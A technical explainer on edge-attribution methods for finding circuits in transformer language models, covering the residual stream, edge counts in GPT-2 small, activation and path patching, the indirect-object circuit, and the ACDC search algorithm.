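# Edge attribution methods for finding circuits in neural networks

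## Networks as graphs of components and edges

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that carries out one behaviour. Researchers describe it as a graph, with the network's components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts compute its outputs. Edge attribution methods are one way to find them. These methods measure or estimate how much the network's output changes when the signal on a single edge changes, and keep the edges with large effects.

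Most of this work studies transformers, the architecture of today's language models, and a surprisingly large share of it studies a single one, GPT-2 small. OpenAI released this model in 2019, and its 117 million parameters make it tiny by current standards. It remains the standard model to study partly because it is convenient. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) still reported its main results on GPT-2 small because it was the only model that all the earlier circuit-finding methods supported.

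### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. A final step turns the vector at the last position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of being the next token.

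Each of the twelve layers in GPT-2 small has twelve attention heads followed by one MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and each key determines that position's weight, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. The MLP processes each position separately, expanding its vector into a larger space, applying a nonlinear function and projecting the result back.

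Transformers are easy to draw as graphs because no component overwrites the vector it works on; each one adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream. They described it as a communication channel, since the stream does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. If $z_u$ stands for the output of component $u$, and $z_0$ for the initial token vectors, then the input to a component $v$ is

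$$h_v = z_0 + \sum_{u \text{ before } v} z_u .$$

Every earlier component has its own term in that sum, and each term is an edge. Chen and colleagues' general rule is that wherever the network computes $f(a+b)$, there is one edge from $a$ to $f$ and another from $b$ to $f$. So a head in the first layer has an edge to the MLP in the twelfth. The head's output is still in the sum that the MLP takes as input, unless a component in between has added the negative of that output. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few heads and neurons do this. Heads in the same layer have no edges to one another because they work in parallel from the same sum.

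Layer normalisation rescales the sum before a component uses it, so a large term from one sender reduces the contribution of the others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, follow the usual practice of folding most of this step into the neighbouring weights and treating the rest as a single scaling factor, which is a fair approximation for a fixed input. The terms are still added together, but the effect of each depends somewhat on the others.

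*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives some evidence that long edges reflect real communication between components and are not just a result of how the graph is drawn. In its analysis of GPT-2, 1,051 of 28,512 possible head-to-head connections passed a statistical test for communication. The median distance from sender to receiver in these connections was five layers, compared with four among all eligible pairs. If only neighbouring layers communicated, the median would have been far lower.

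### Counting the edges of GPT-2 small

The graph of GPT-2 small has 158 nodes: 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs, an input node for the initial vectors and an output node for the final scores. Each head uses the residual stream separately for its queries, keys and values. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what it copies from there. A sender can affect one of these without affecting the others, so the usual graph has three edges from each sender to each head.

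At the start of layer $\ell$, with layers numbered from 1 to 12, the residual stream is the sum of the input and thirteen outputs from each earlier layer (twelve heads and one MLP), which makes $1 + 13(\ell-1)$ terms. Over the twelve layers, these add up to 870. Each layer has twelve heads with three inputs each, and every term has an edge to each of these 36 inputs, so the heads receive $36 \times 870 = 31{,}320$ edges in total. The MLP comes after the heads in its layer, so it also receives their twelve outputs and has $13\ell$ incoming edges. The output node receives an edge from each of the 157 other nodes.

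| Receiver | Incoming edges in layer $\ell$ | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | $36 \times (1 + 13(\ell-1))$ | $36 \times 870 = 31{,}320$ |
| MLPs | $13\ell$ | $13 \times 78 = 1{,}014$ |
| Output | n/a | 157 |
| All | | 32,491 |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, group the edges differently and get the same total. They count 28,512 edges between two heads, 3,744 between a head and either an MLP or the input, 78 among the MLPs and the input, and 157 into the output.

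The same network can have different edge counts, because the graph is partly a choice. If each sender has one edge to each head instead of three, GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists finer options, such as a node for each neuron or for each token position. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), where every component has a separate node at every position, the graph of GPT-2 small grows to about 593,000 edges for one set of short prompts, and that of Llama-3-8B to about 25.7 million. Even without positions, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. The number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, and much of the work on faster methods is a response to this growth.

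### Clean and corrupted inputs

The graph shows every route a signal could take. To find the routes that a behaviour depends on, researchers compare the network's activity on two prompts.

The most common example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which found a circuit in GPT-2 small for a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt opens "When Mary and John went to the store" and continues "John gave a bottle of milk to". The next word should be "Mary", since John is the giver. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time.

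That prompt is the clean input, which elicits the behaviour. The corrupted input is a matched prompt that does not elicit it, or that calls for a different answer. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) change the second "John" to "Sally", so that Sally gives the milk. Because John is no longer the giver, "John" and "Mary" become about equally probable. The two prompts differ only in that one name, so any difference in the network's activations comes from it.

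The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components an experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the options for this task. If Mary becomes the giver, the correct answer changes to "John", and the comparison identifies the components that track which name is the indirect object. If all three names change, it identifies nearly every component that handles names. The comparison misses components that have the same output on both prompts, however much they contribute. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden. Comparing the two can reveal where the network handles the person, but it will miss any part that makes the answer a country.

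### What to put in place of a signal

Ablation means replacing an activation to remove the information in it. The three common replacements are the zero vector, an average over many inputs, and the value that the same component has on the corrupted input. Papers also call the last of these interchange, resample or counterfactual ablation, with small differences in how they pick the other input.

Wang and colleagues objected to switching off a component by setting its output to zero, because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a sender's average output as a constant offset, and zero removes that offset along with the information. Wang and colleagues also found that zeroing gave noisy results, and they used averages instead. They took these averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but removed the identity of the giver. However, the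 mean of many activations may be a vector that the network never produces on any text. Corrupted-input values avoid this problem because the component does take them on some prompt, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

Li and Janson argue that replacing a component's output can do harm in two ways. It can delete information that the network needed, which is what the experimenter wants to measure, or it can "spoof" later components by giving them false or incoherent input. To separate the two, they searched for the constant that does the least damage in place of each component's output. Any constant deletes all of the component's information about the prompt, so damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing. On the indirect-object task, the minimum damage for the median component of GPT-2 small was only 11.1% of the damage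 from zeros and 33.0% of the damage from averages, so most of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing.

The figure was 88.9% against corrupted-input values, though this comparison makes them look slightly better than they are. A corrupted prompt shares most of its tokens with the clean one, so its activations may retain some useful information, as Li and Janson point out. Corrupted-input values also require a well-matched partner for every prompt, which is easy to write for template sentences about Mary and John but hard for ordinary text.

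Corrupted-input values are a good default, but they don't suit every purpose. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* prefers them, yet on two tiny transformers that implement known programs, its search did poorly with corrupted values and recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. Chen and colleagues use zeros because they want subgraphs that can do the task alone, with no input from the rest of the network. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also use zeros, and their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with averages.

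### Activation patching, one edge at a time

Activation patching runs a network on one input, sets chosen activations to their values from another input, and measures the change in the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The first stores the activations on the clean prompt, the second records the output on the corrupted prompt, and the third repeats the corrupted prompt with one component's activation restored to its clean value. If this restores the correct answer, the component carried information important for producing it.

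Edge methods mostly patch in the opposite direction. They start from the clean prompt, insert a corrupted value and check whether the behaviour gets worse. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. If a behaviour needs two components at once, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough, corrupting one has no effect, so a search that corrupts one component at a time will miss both. This is a limitation for language models, which contain backup components.

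For a single edge from $u$ to $v$, write $z_u$ for the sender's output on the clean input $x$, $z'_u$ for its output on the corrupted input, and $M$ for whatever measure of the output the researcher has chosen. The effect of patching the edge is

$$\Delta_{u \to v} = M\big(x \;\big|\; h_v \leftarrow h_v - z_u + z'_u\big) - M(x).$$

The effect of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is the change in $M$ from the clean run when only $u$'s term in the sum that $v$ receives is swapped, and $v$ and everything after it run as usual. The other components that read from $u$ still receive its clean output directly, though some may change because they are downstream of $v$. When $v$ is a head, the swap applies to only one of its query, key or value inputs. If $M$ is high for correct answers, a large negative effect means that the edge helps the model answer correctly. Measuring every edge of GPT-2 small takes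 32,491 patched runs for each pair of prompts.

Patching whole nodes would require far fewer tests, because GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLPs, but it doesn't show which edges matter. A head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges: 396 to the query, key and value inputs of later heads, 12 to MLPs and one to the output. Patching the head changes the signal on all of them at once, so a large effect may come only from the head's influence on the query of one later head. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that node patching cannot tell apart. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B also takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching the direct edge from A to the output distinguishes them, because that edge carries a relevant signal only in the second arrangement.

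Selecting edges also produces smaller circuits. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits made of whole nodes did poorly in their benchmark. They suggest this is probably because including a node also includes all its outgoing edges, even those not used for the task.

### What defines a task

A circuit is specific to a task, which is defined by three choices: the dataset of clean prompts, the corrupted input paired with each prompt, and the measure $M$ of the output. Changing the corrupted inputs can change the task. Mueller and colleagues note that if the corruption replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, rather than simply producing the indirect object.

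Two output measures recur throughout the literature:

- The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, here $\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$.
- The KL divergence, $\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$, measures how far the patched network's next-token probabilities $Q$ lie from the original probabilities $P$, and is zero only when the two are identical.

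Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on their prompts. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The logit difference compares only these two names, whereas the KL divergence measures any change in the model's prediction, including changes unrelated to the names.

Once these choices are fixed, a circuit is a subgraph that preserves the network's behaviour on the task when every edge outside it carries a corrupted signal. Hanna and colleagues add that it should be the smallest such subgraph. However, Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically test whether a set of components is sufficient, without claiming that it is the smallest such set.

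## Path patching: testing one route through the network

Path patching is activation patching restricted to chosen routes between components, while the other routes keep their original activations. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to find the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects. Path patching separates an attention head's direct effect on the output from its effect through later heads, whereas patching the whole head combines the two.

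### Four runs of the model

Each test has a sender and a receiver. The sender is an attention head. The receiver is either the query, key or value input of later heads, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. A test takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store all activations. Wang and colleagues used corrupted prompts with three unrelated names, so that no name appears twice.
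2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store all activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, with the sender's output set to its corrupted value and every other head's output frozen at its clean value. The MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Store the value that the receiver takes.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, with only the receiver set to that stored value. Everything after the receiver recomputes as usual. The score is the change in the logit difference from the ordinary clean run.

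Freezing the other heads in the third run isolates the route. If the sender influences the receiver through another head B, B's frozen output blocks that influence. The MLPs stay unfrozen, so a route from the sender through an MLP to the receiver still counts as direct. Freezing the MLPs as well gives the single-edge patch described earlier. Barez and colleagues use "path patching" in this narrower sense.

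The fourth run leaves every component after the receiver unfrozen, so the change spreads from the receiver through all of them. The test therefore isolates only the part of the route between sender and receiver.

### Working backwards to the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues first made the final residual stream the receiver and tested every head as a sender, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

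Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference. In the example where John gives Mary a bottle of milk, these heads attend mostly to "Mary". They also seem to copy whatever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among each head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads "name mover heads".

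Wang and colleagues next looked for the heads that shape the name movers' queries and keys so that the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They reasoned that the key at "Mary" probably holds little information about the task, since the name comes so early in the sentence, so they made the name movers' queries the receiver. They found four heads that attend from the last word to the second "John", and called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John".

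The S-inhibition heads send two signals about John: which name to avoid, and which position to avoid. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from prompts that kept, randomised or inverted one of the signals. The resulting logit difference was approximately

$$2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}},$$

where each $s$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. Position therefore matters more than the name itself. With both signals inverted, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

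Path patching found most of the remaining classes of heads by continuing backwards through the values and keys of the S-inhibition heads, and then through the keys of the heads found there. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads.

| Class | Heads | Receiver in the test that found them | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Output | Copy the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Output | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
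| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Name movers' queries | Reduce the name movers' attention to John |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S-inhibition values and keys | Signal that John has appeared before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S-inhibition values and keys | Give a similar signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Induction heads' keys | Copy information about each token to the next position |
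| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Output, with the name movers removed | Mostly copy names when the name movers cannot |

Together, these heads find the name that appears twice, stop attending to it, and copy the remaining name.

The negative name movers lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later gave a more specific account, in which both heads lower the score of a token that the model is already predicting. But in the larger GPT-2 Medium, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found a negative head that helps the model choose the right name by lowering the score of the subject's name.

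Wang and colleagues did not expect to find the backup heads. They removed all three name movers to check for copies they had missed, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with the name movers gone, heads that had mattered little before were now the main contributors. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured this change for head 10.6. Its direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.07 to 0.21 once the name movers were gone, while a random comparison head's contribution stayed near zero.

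Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so rewards redundancy. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation in Pythia-1B, and *Copy Suppression* points out that the Pythia models were trained without dropout.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the circuit retained 87% of the full model's logit difference. It did worse on a test of completeness, in which they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, both should get worse by similar amounts. But a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two logit differences, compared with the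 full model's original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, and the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP after the first layer.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a weakness in the model. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating Mary's name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence about Mary having a good day, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they repeated "John" once more instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit, given enough effort.

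### From one sender to any set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned the technique into a way to test hypotheses. A hypothesis lists the complete paths from input to output that matter for a behaviour. The test gives the clean input to those paths and the corrupted input to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

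The difficulty is that paths share components, so a component on both an important and an unimportant path would need two inputs at once. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this by copying. Wherever several later components use the same result, each gets its own copy of everything that produced it, until every path has its own input. They illustrate this with a two-layer network in which $A = f_0(x) + x$ and the output is $f_1(A) + A$. After copying, the network has four inputs, one for each path:

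$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

Setting all four to the same $x$ gives back the original network.

Suppose $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(a) = a^2$, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. On the clean input, $A = 3$ and the output is $9 + 3 = 12$.

| What gets the corrupted input | Calculation | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(2+1)^2 + 2 + 1$ | 12 | 0 |
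| $f_0$ on both its routes ($x_1$ and $x_3$) | $(0+1)^2 + 0 + 1$ | 2 | 10 |
| $f_0$ only on its route through $f_1$ ($x_3$) | $(0+1)^2 + 2 + 1$ | 4 | 8 |
| $f_0$ only on its direct route ($x_1$) | $(2+1)^2 + 0 + 1$ | 10 | 2 |
| Everything | $0^2 + 0 + 0$ | 0 | 12 |

Ordinary activation patching of $f_0$ would give only the total effect of 10. Path patching splits this total by path and shows that most of it goes through $f_1$.

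To score a hypothesis $H$, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the average unexplained effect:

$$\text{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_c)}\Big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x_r$ is the clean input, $x_c$ the corrupted one, $G$ the original network, and $G_H$ the network with the corrupted input on every path that $H$ calls unimportant. The function $\delta$ measures how different two outputs are, for example by their absolute difference or KL divergence. Dividing by the average total effect (ATE), which is the change when every path gets the corrupted input, gives the proportion explained:

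$$1 - \frac{\text{AUE}(H)}{\text{ATE}(H)} .$$

In the example, the hypothesis that only $f_0$'s direct route is unimportant leaves 2 of 12 unexplained, so it scores 83%. The hypothesis that only $f_0$'s route through $f_1$ is unimportant scores 33%. The score can be negative, because testing a bad hypothesis can change the output more than corrupting everything does.

The average unexplained effect is the mean absolute error across examples. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score instead compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out and make a circuit look better than it is.

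Neither score shows that a list of paths is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. A hypothesis that includes any majority of them explains 100% of the behaviour, even if it leaves out the rest.

### How much the standard account of induction explains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their method on induction, the continuation of a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Nathan" and later a token "N", the model predicts "athan". Elhage and colleagues had explained this with two attention heads. At each position, a previous-token head in an early layer records the preceding token. An induction head in a later layer attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the token at that position.

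The test used a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, run on 100,000 passages of ordinary web text. The model had one clear previous-token head and two induction heads. The initial hypothesis was that the induction heads' values depend only on the token to be copied, their queries only on the current token, and their keys only on the previous-token head. Individually, these claims explained 64.1%, 48.7% and about 53% of the effect, where 0% is the score for claiming that the induction heads don't matter. Together they explained 28.2%.

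Three rounds of changes improved the score:

- Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, where their output is just a transformed copy of the token. The induction heads can read the token from there as well as from the initial vector. Adding these routes gave a position-aware hypothesis that explained 48.6%.
- The keys had barely improved, which suggested that the model matches more than one preceding token. Allowing a window of three tokens raised the score to 55.2%.
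- Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked at the individual tokens that the patched model predicted worse than the original. Many were repeated names, such as "Newport". One of the induction heads also seems to raise the score of earlier tokens that are likely to recur, whether or not the words before them match. They called this parroting, and including its routes brought the score to 73.5%.

So the textbook account covers less than a third of what these heads do on ordinary text, even in a two-layer model. Each round that improved the score also added paths, and a hypothesis that includes every path scores 100% by definition but explains nothing. A higher score is therefore useful only if the list of paths stays short.

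### Too many tests and too many choices

The number of complete paths grows exponentially with depth. In the usual graph of GPT-2 small, each layer multiplies the number of paths by 74. A path can enter the layer's twelve heads through any of 36 inputs or take the skip connection around them, which gives 37 options, and the MLP doubles that. Twelve layers give $74^{12}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ paths, so testing them all is infeasible.

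Testing senders one receiver at a time takes far less computation, but it still takes a lot in large models. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used Gemma-2-2B to check how well its path-patching results generalise, because patching Llama-3.1-70B took too much computation.

The researcher also has to decide which receivers to follow. Wang and colleagues chose the name movers' queries by reasoning about the task, but another researcher might have chosen differently. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, replaced this judgement with a rule adapted from Zhang and Nanda. A head enters the circuit if its effect exceeds the average by a chosen number of standard deviations, and then becomes a receiver itself. On the indirect-object task, the rule found 21 heads that restored 97% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Manual path patching found 15 heads that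 restored 76%, and the two circuits had 14 heads in common. On a task about gendered pronouns, however, the manual circuit restored 80% and the automatic one 75%.

The rule also leaves much of the judgement to whoever sets its thresholds. Across the settings that Andersen and colleagues tried on the indirect-object task, the circuit had from 13 to 115 heads and restored between 27% and 114% of the logit difference. A figure above 100% probably means that the circuit leaves out heads that lower the score of the right answer. ACDC's automated search over edges also depends on a threshold.

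Andersen and colleagues' Accelerated Path Patching reduces the compute needed by discarding heads before patching begins. It uses FLAP, a pruning algorithm that scores heads from their weights and activations in a few quick runs. Ordinary FLAP often removes heads that become active only on a particular pattern, such as induction heads. Andersen and colleagues therefore added a contrastive version, which scores each head by how much its activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts. This version can miss heads that behave the same way on both prompts, such as previous-token heads. The method therefore keeps every head that either version selects, removes the others (at least 56% of all heads), and runs automatic path patching on those that remain.

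This cut computation by 60% to 93% across four models and five tasks. The circuits were somewhat worse, restoring an average of 70% of the logit difference compared with 76% for full path patching. Agreement between the two methods varied a lot:

| Model and task | Heads, full method | Heads, accelerated | Heads in both | Restored, full | Restored, accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 21 | 19 | 18 | 97% | 82% |
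| GPT-2 large, indirect object | 193 | 92 | 92 | 93% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induction | 10 | 6 | 4 | 68% | 65% |

The accelerated method does save time, but it can't recover a head lost in pruning, and on GPT-2 large it missed more than half of the original circuit. It may be most useful for trying many thresholds on a large model without much compute, a use that Andersen and colleagues suggest.

### When paths interact

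The effects of individual paths don't always sum to their combined effect, and faster testing doesn't fix this. In the two-layer example, $f_1$ receives $x$ by two routes. Corrupting the route through $f_0$ changes the output by 8, and corrupting the skip connection into $f_1$ changes it by 5. Corrupting both changes it by only 9, because $f_1$ squares the sum of its inputs. The separate effects of the four paths are 1, 2, 5 and 8, which total 16, but corrupting everything changes the output by only 12.

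MLPs and attention are nonlinear, so real transformers have interactions of this kind too. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) handles them by splitting an MLP's output into what it would produce from each input alone, plus a compensation term for the remainder. With $f_1$ in the example, $3^2$ becomes $2^2 + 1^2$ plus a compensation of 4. The split is exact, but it only gives the interaction its own place in the graph, without determining which path the 4 belongs to.

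Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, tried to measure single paths exactly. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, follows a change along one path and nowhere else. For a path from $a$ through $b$ and $c$ to the output, it computes

$$\Delta_a = f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a), \qquad \Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b), \qquad \Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c),$$

where $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_c$ are the components' clean inputs and $x'_a$ is the corrupted input to $a$. It then adds $\Delta_c$ to the final residual stream and reads off the new logits. In the two-layer example, the path through $f_0$ and $f_1$ gives $\Delta = -2$ and then $1^2 - 3^2 = -8$, the same 8 as before. Wang and colleagues' procedure would let a changed $b$ influence every later component, whereas here it influences only $c$. The calculation is also cheap, because only the components on the path have to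 run.

To avoid testing every path, Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the output and extend a path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a longer path has no more effect than the shorter one it extends. The assumption can fail if two routes into a component cancel each other out. Corrupting the component's whole output then changes nothing, and the search stops before reaching either route.

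On the indirect-object task, the method recovered 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. It has not worked well on larger models. In a 2025 competition (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*), it was among the best methods on GPT-2 small but among the weakest on Qwen-2.5. Brunello and colleagues think their search found too few edges in Qwen-2.5, which has more layers. The search would find more with a lower threshold, but the number of paths to evaluate grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

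## ACDC: removing edges under a KL-divergence threshold

The number of paths through a transformer grows exponentially with depth, but the number of edges grows far more slowly, so a search can test every edge. Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced such a search, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* to automate the backwards search that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. The researcher still chooses the task, the corrupted prompts and how finely to divide the network, and ACDC then runs the patching experiments.

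### From the output back to the input

ACDC starts with the full graph $G$ and removes edges until a smaller graph $H$ remains. To run $H$ on a pair of prompts, it gives the network the clean prompt $x_i$ but sets every removed edge to its value on the corrupted prompt $x'_i$. It then measures how far the predictions of $H$ lie from those of the full model, using the KL divergence averaged over $n$ pairs:

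$$D(G\,\|\,H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t P_G(t \mid x_i)\,\log\frac{P_G(t \mid x_i)}{P_H(t \mid x_i, x'_i)} .$$

The search has five steps:

1. Run the full model on the clean prompts and store its predictions. Run it on the corrupted prompts and store all activations. Set $H = G$, so the divergence starts at zero.
2. Sort the components from the output back to the input.
3. At the first component, take one incoming edge $e$, remove it temporarily, and run the network again.
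4. Remove the edge for good if the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, that is, if $D(G\,\|\,H \setminus e) - D(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$. Otherwise put it back.
5. Test the component's other incoming edges in the same way, then move to the next component. The edges left at the end are the circuit.

Working backwards from the output saves effort. Once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, its incoming edges can't affect the output, so ACDC can remove them without testing them.

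The single-edge effect defined earlier measures the effect of patching one edge in an otherwise clean run. ACDC instead tests each edge with all earlier removals still in place. Later decisions therefore depend on earlier ones, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out.

ACDC also never returns to an edge it has kept, even if later removals make that edge unnecessary. Suppose it keeps the edge from $u$ to $v$ and later removes every edge into $u$. Then $u$ computes its corrupted output anyway, so the edge to $v$ does nothing. Conmy and colleagues cleaned up such cases in their main indirect-object run by deleting every edge that no longer lay on a path from the input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) fixes the problem more thoroughly with a greedy search that goes through the remaining components repeatedly until it can remove nothing more. This requires at least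 one extra pass through the circuit.

### What the threshold controls

A lower threshold keeps more edges. On the indirect-object task, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with $\tau = 0.0575$ and got a circuit with nine attention heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found manually. With $\tau = 0.00398$, and with separate edges for queries, keys and values, the circuit had 443 edges, about 1.3% of the graph. It included more of the known heads, but also several that Wang and colleagues had not found.

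The threshold has no standard value. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) used 0.03 for the same task on its own small models. ACDC decides whether to keep or remove each edge but doesn't give it a score, so a researcher who wants circuits of several sizes has to rerun the whole search at several thresholds.

The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the KL divergence, but not the total rise. Since the divergence starts at zero, the final divergence is the sum of the rises that ACDC accepted. In one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments, a threshold of 0.095 led to a circuit with a divergence of 1.2, more than twelve times the threshold. A threshold of 0.005 led to a divergence of 0.33, or 66 times the threshold. Even a low threshold doesn't guarantee that the circuit behaves like the model, so the finished circuit has to be tested separately.

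Removing a single edge usually changes the model's output very little. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median KL score of about $9 \times 10^{-7}$ for edges of GPT-2 small removed one at a time, which is thousands of times smaller than the thresholds above. The choice of threshold therefore matters mainly for the few edges with larger effects, and for edges whose effects grow once other edges are gone.

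### Why the visiting order matters

ACDC can treat two identical edges differently. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6, "John" 0.3, and all other tokens a combined 0.1, and that two edges each add 0.2 to Mary's logit. Removing one edge raises the divergence from 0 to 0.005. Removing the other as well raises it by another 0.015, to 0.020. With a threshold of 0.01, ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other.

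This happens because the KL divergence between two nearby distributions grows roughly with the square of the difference between them. The more the subgraph's output already differs from the model's, the more each further step in the same direction increases the KL divergence. The logit difference, by contrast, would have fallen by 0.2 each time.

Redundant components have a more serious version of this problem. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which two heads output $x$ and $y$, and an MLP computes

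$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs of 0 and 1 this is a logical OR, since the result is 1 if either head outputs 1. On the test prompt both heads output 1. Setting $x$ to zero leaves the result at $1 - \text{ReLU}(0) = 1$, so ACDC removes that edge. Setting $y$ to zero as well gives $1 - \text{ReLU}(1) = 0$, so ACDC keeps the edge from the second head. The circuit it returns has one head where the true mechanism has two, and the order of the tests decides which.

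Finding one input to an OR gate is still better than patching each edge separately in a clean model, which would miss both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that these incomplete OR gates are a major reason why circuits differ between runs, and proposes running the search in both patching directions. The search that puts clean values into a corrupted run finds both inputs to an OR gate but only some of the inputs to an AND gate, so edges that appear only in that search probably belong to OR gates.

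By default, ACDC tests the senders to each component from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. On an induction task in a two-layer model, Conmy and colleagues got better results by testing the heads in each layer in ascending order. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and are numbered arbitrarily, so an arbitrary choice of order affected the result. Anyone who relies on a particular edge in an ACDC circuit should probably check that ACDC still keeps it when the order changes.

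### The cost of testing every edge

ACDC needs about one forward pass on the batch of prompts for each edge it tests, because it stores the corrupted activations once and reuses the current subgraph's KL divergence, which it computed when it last removed an edge.

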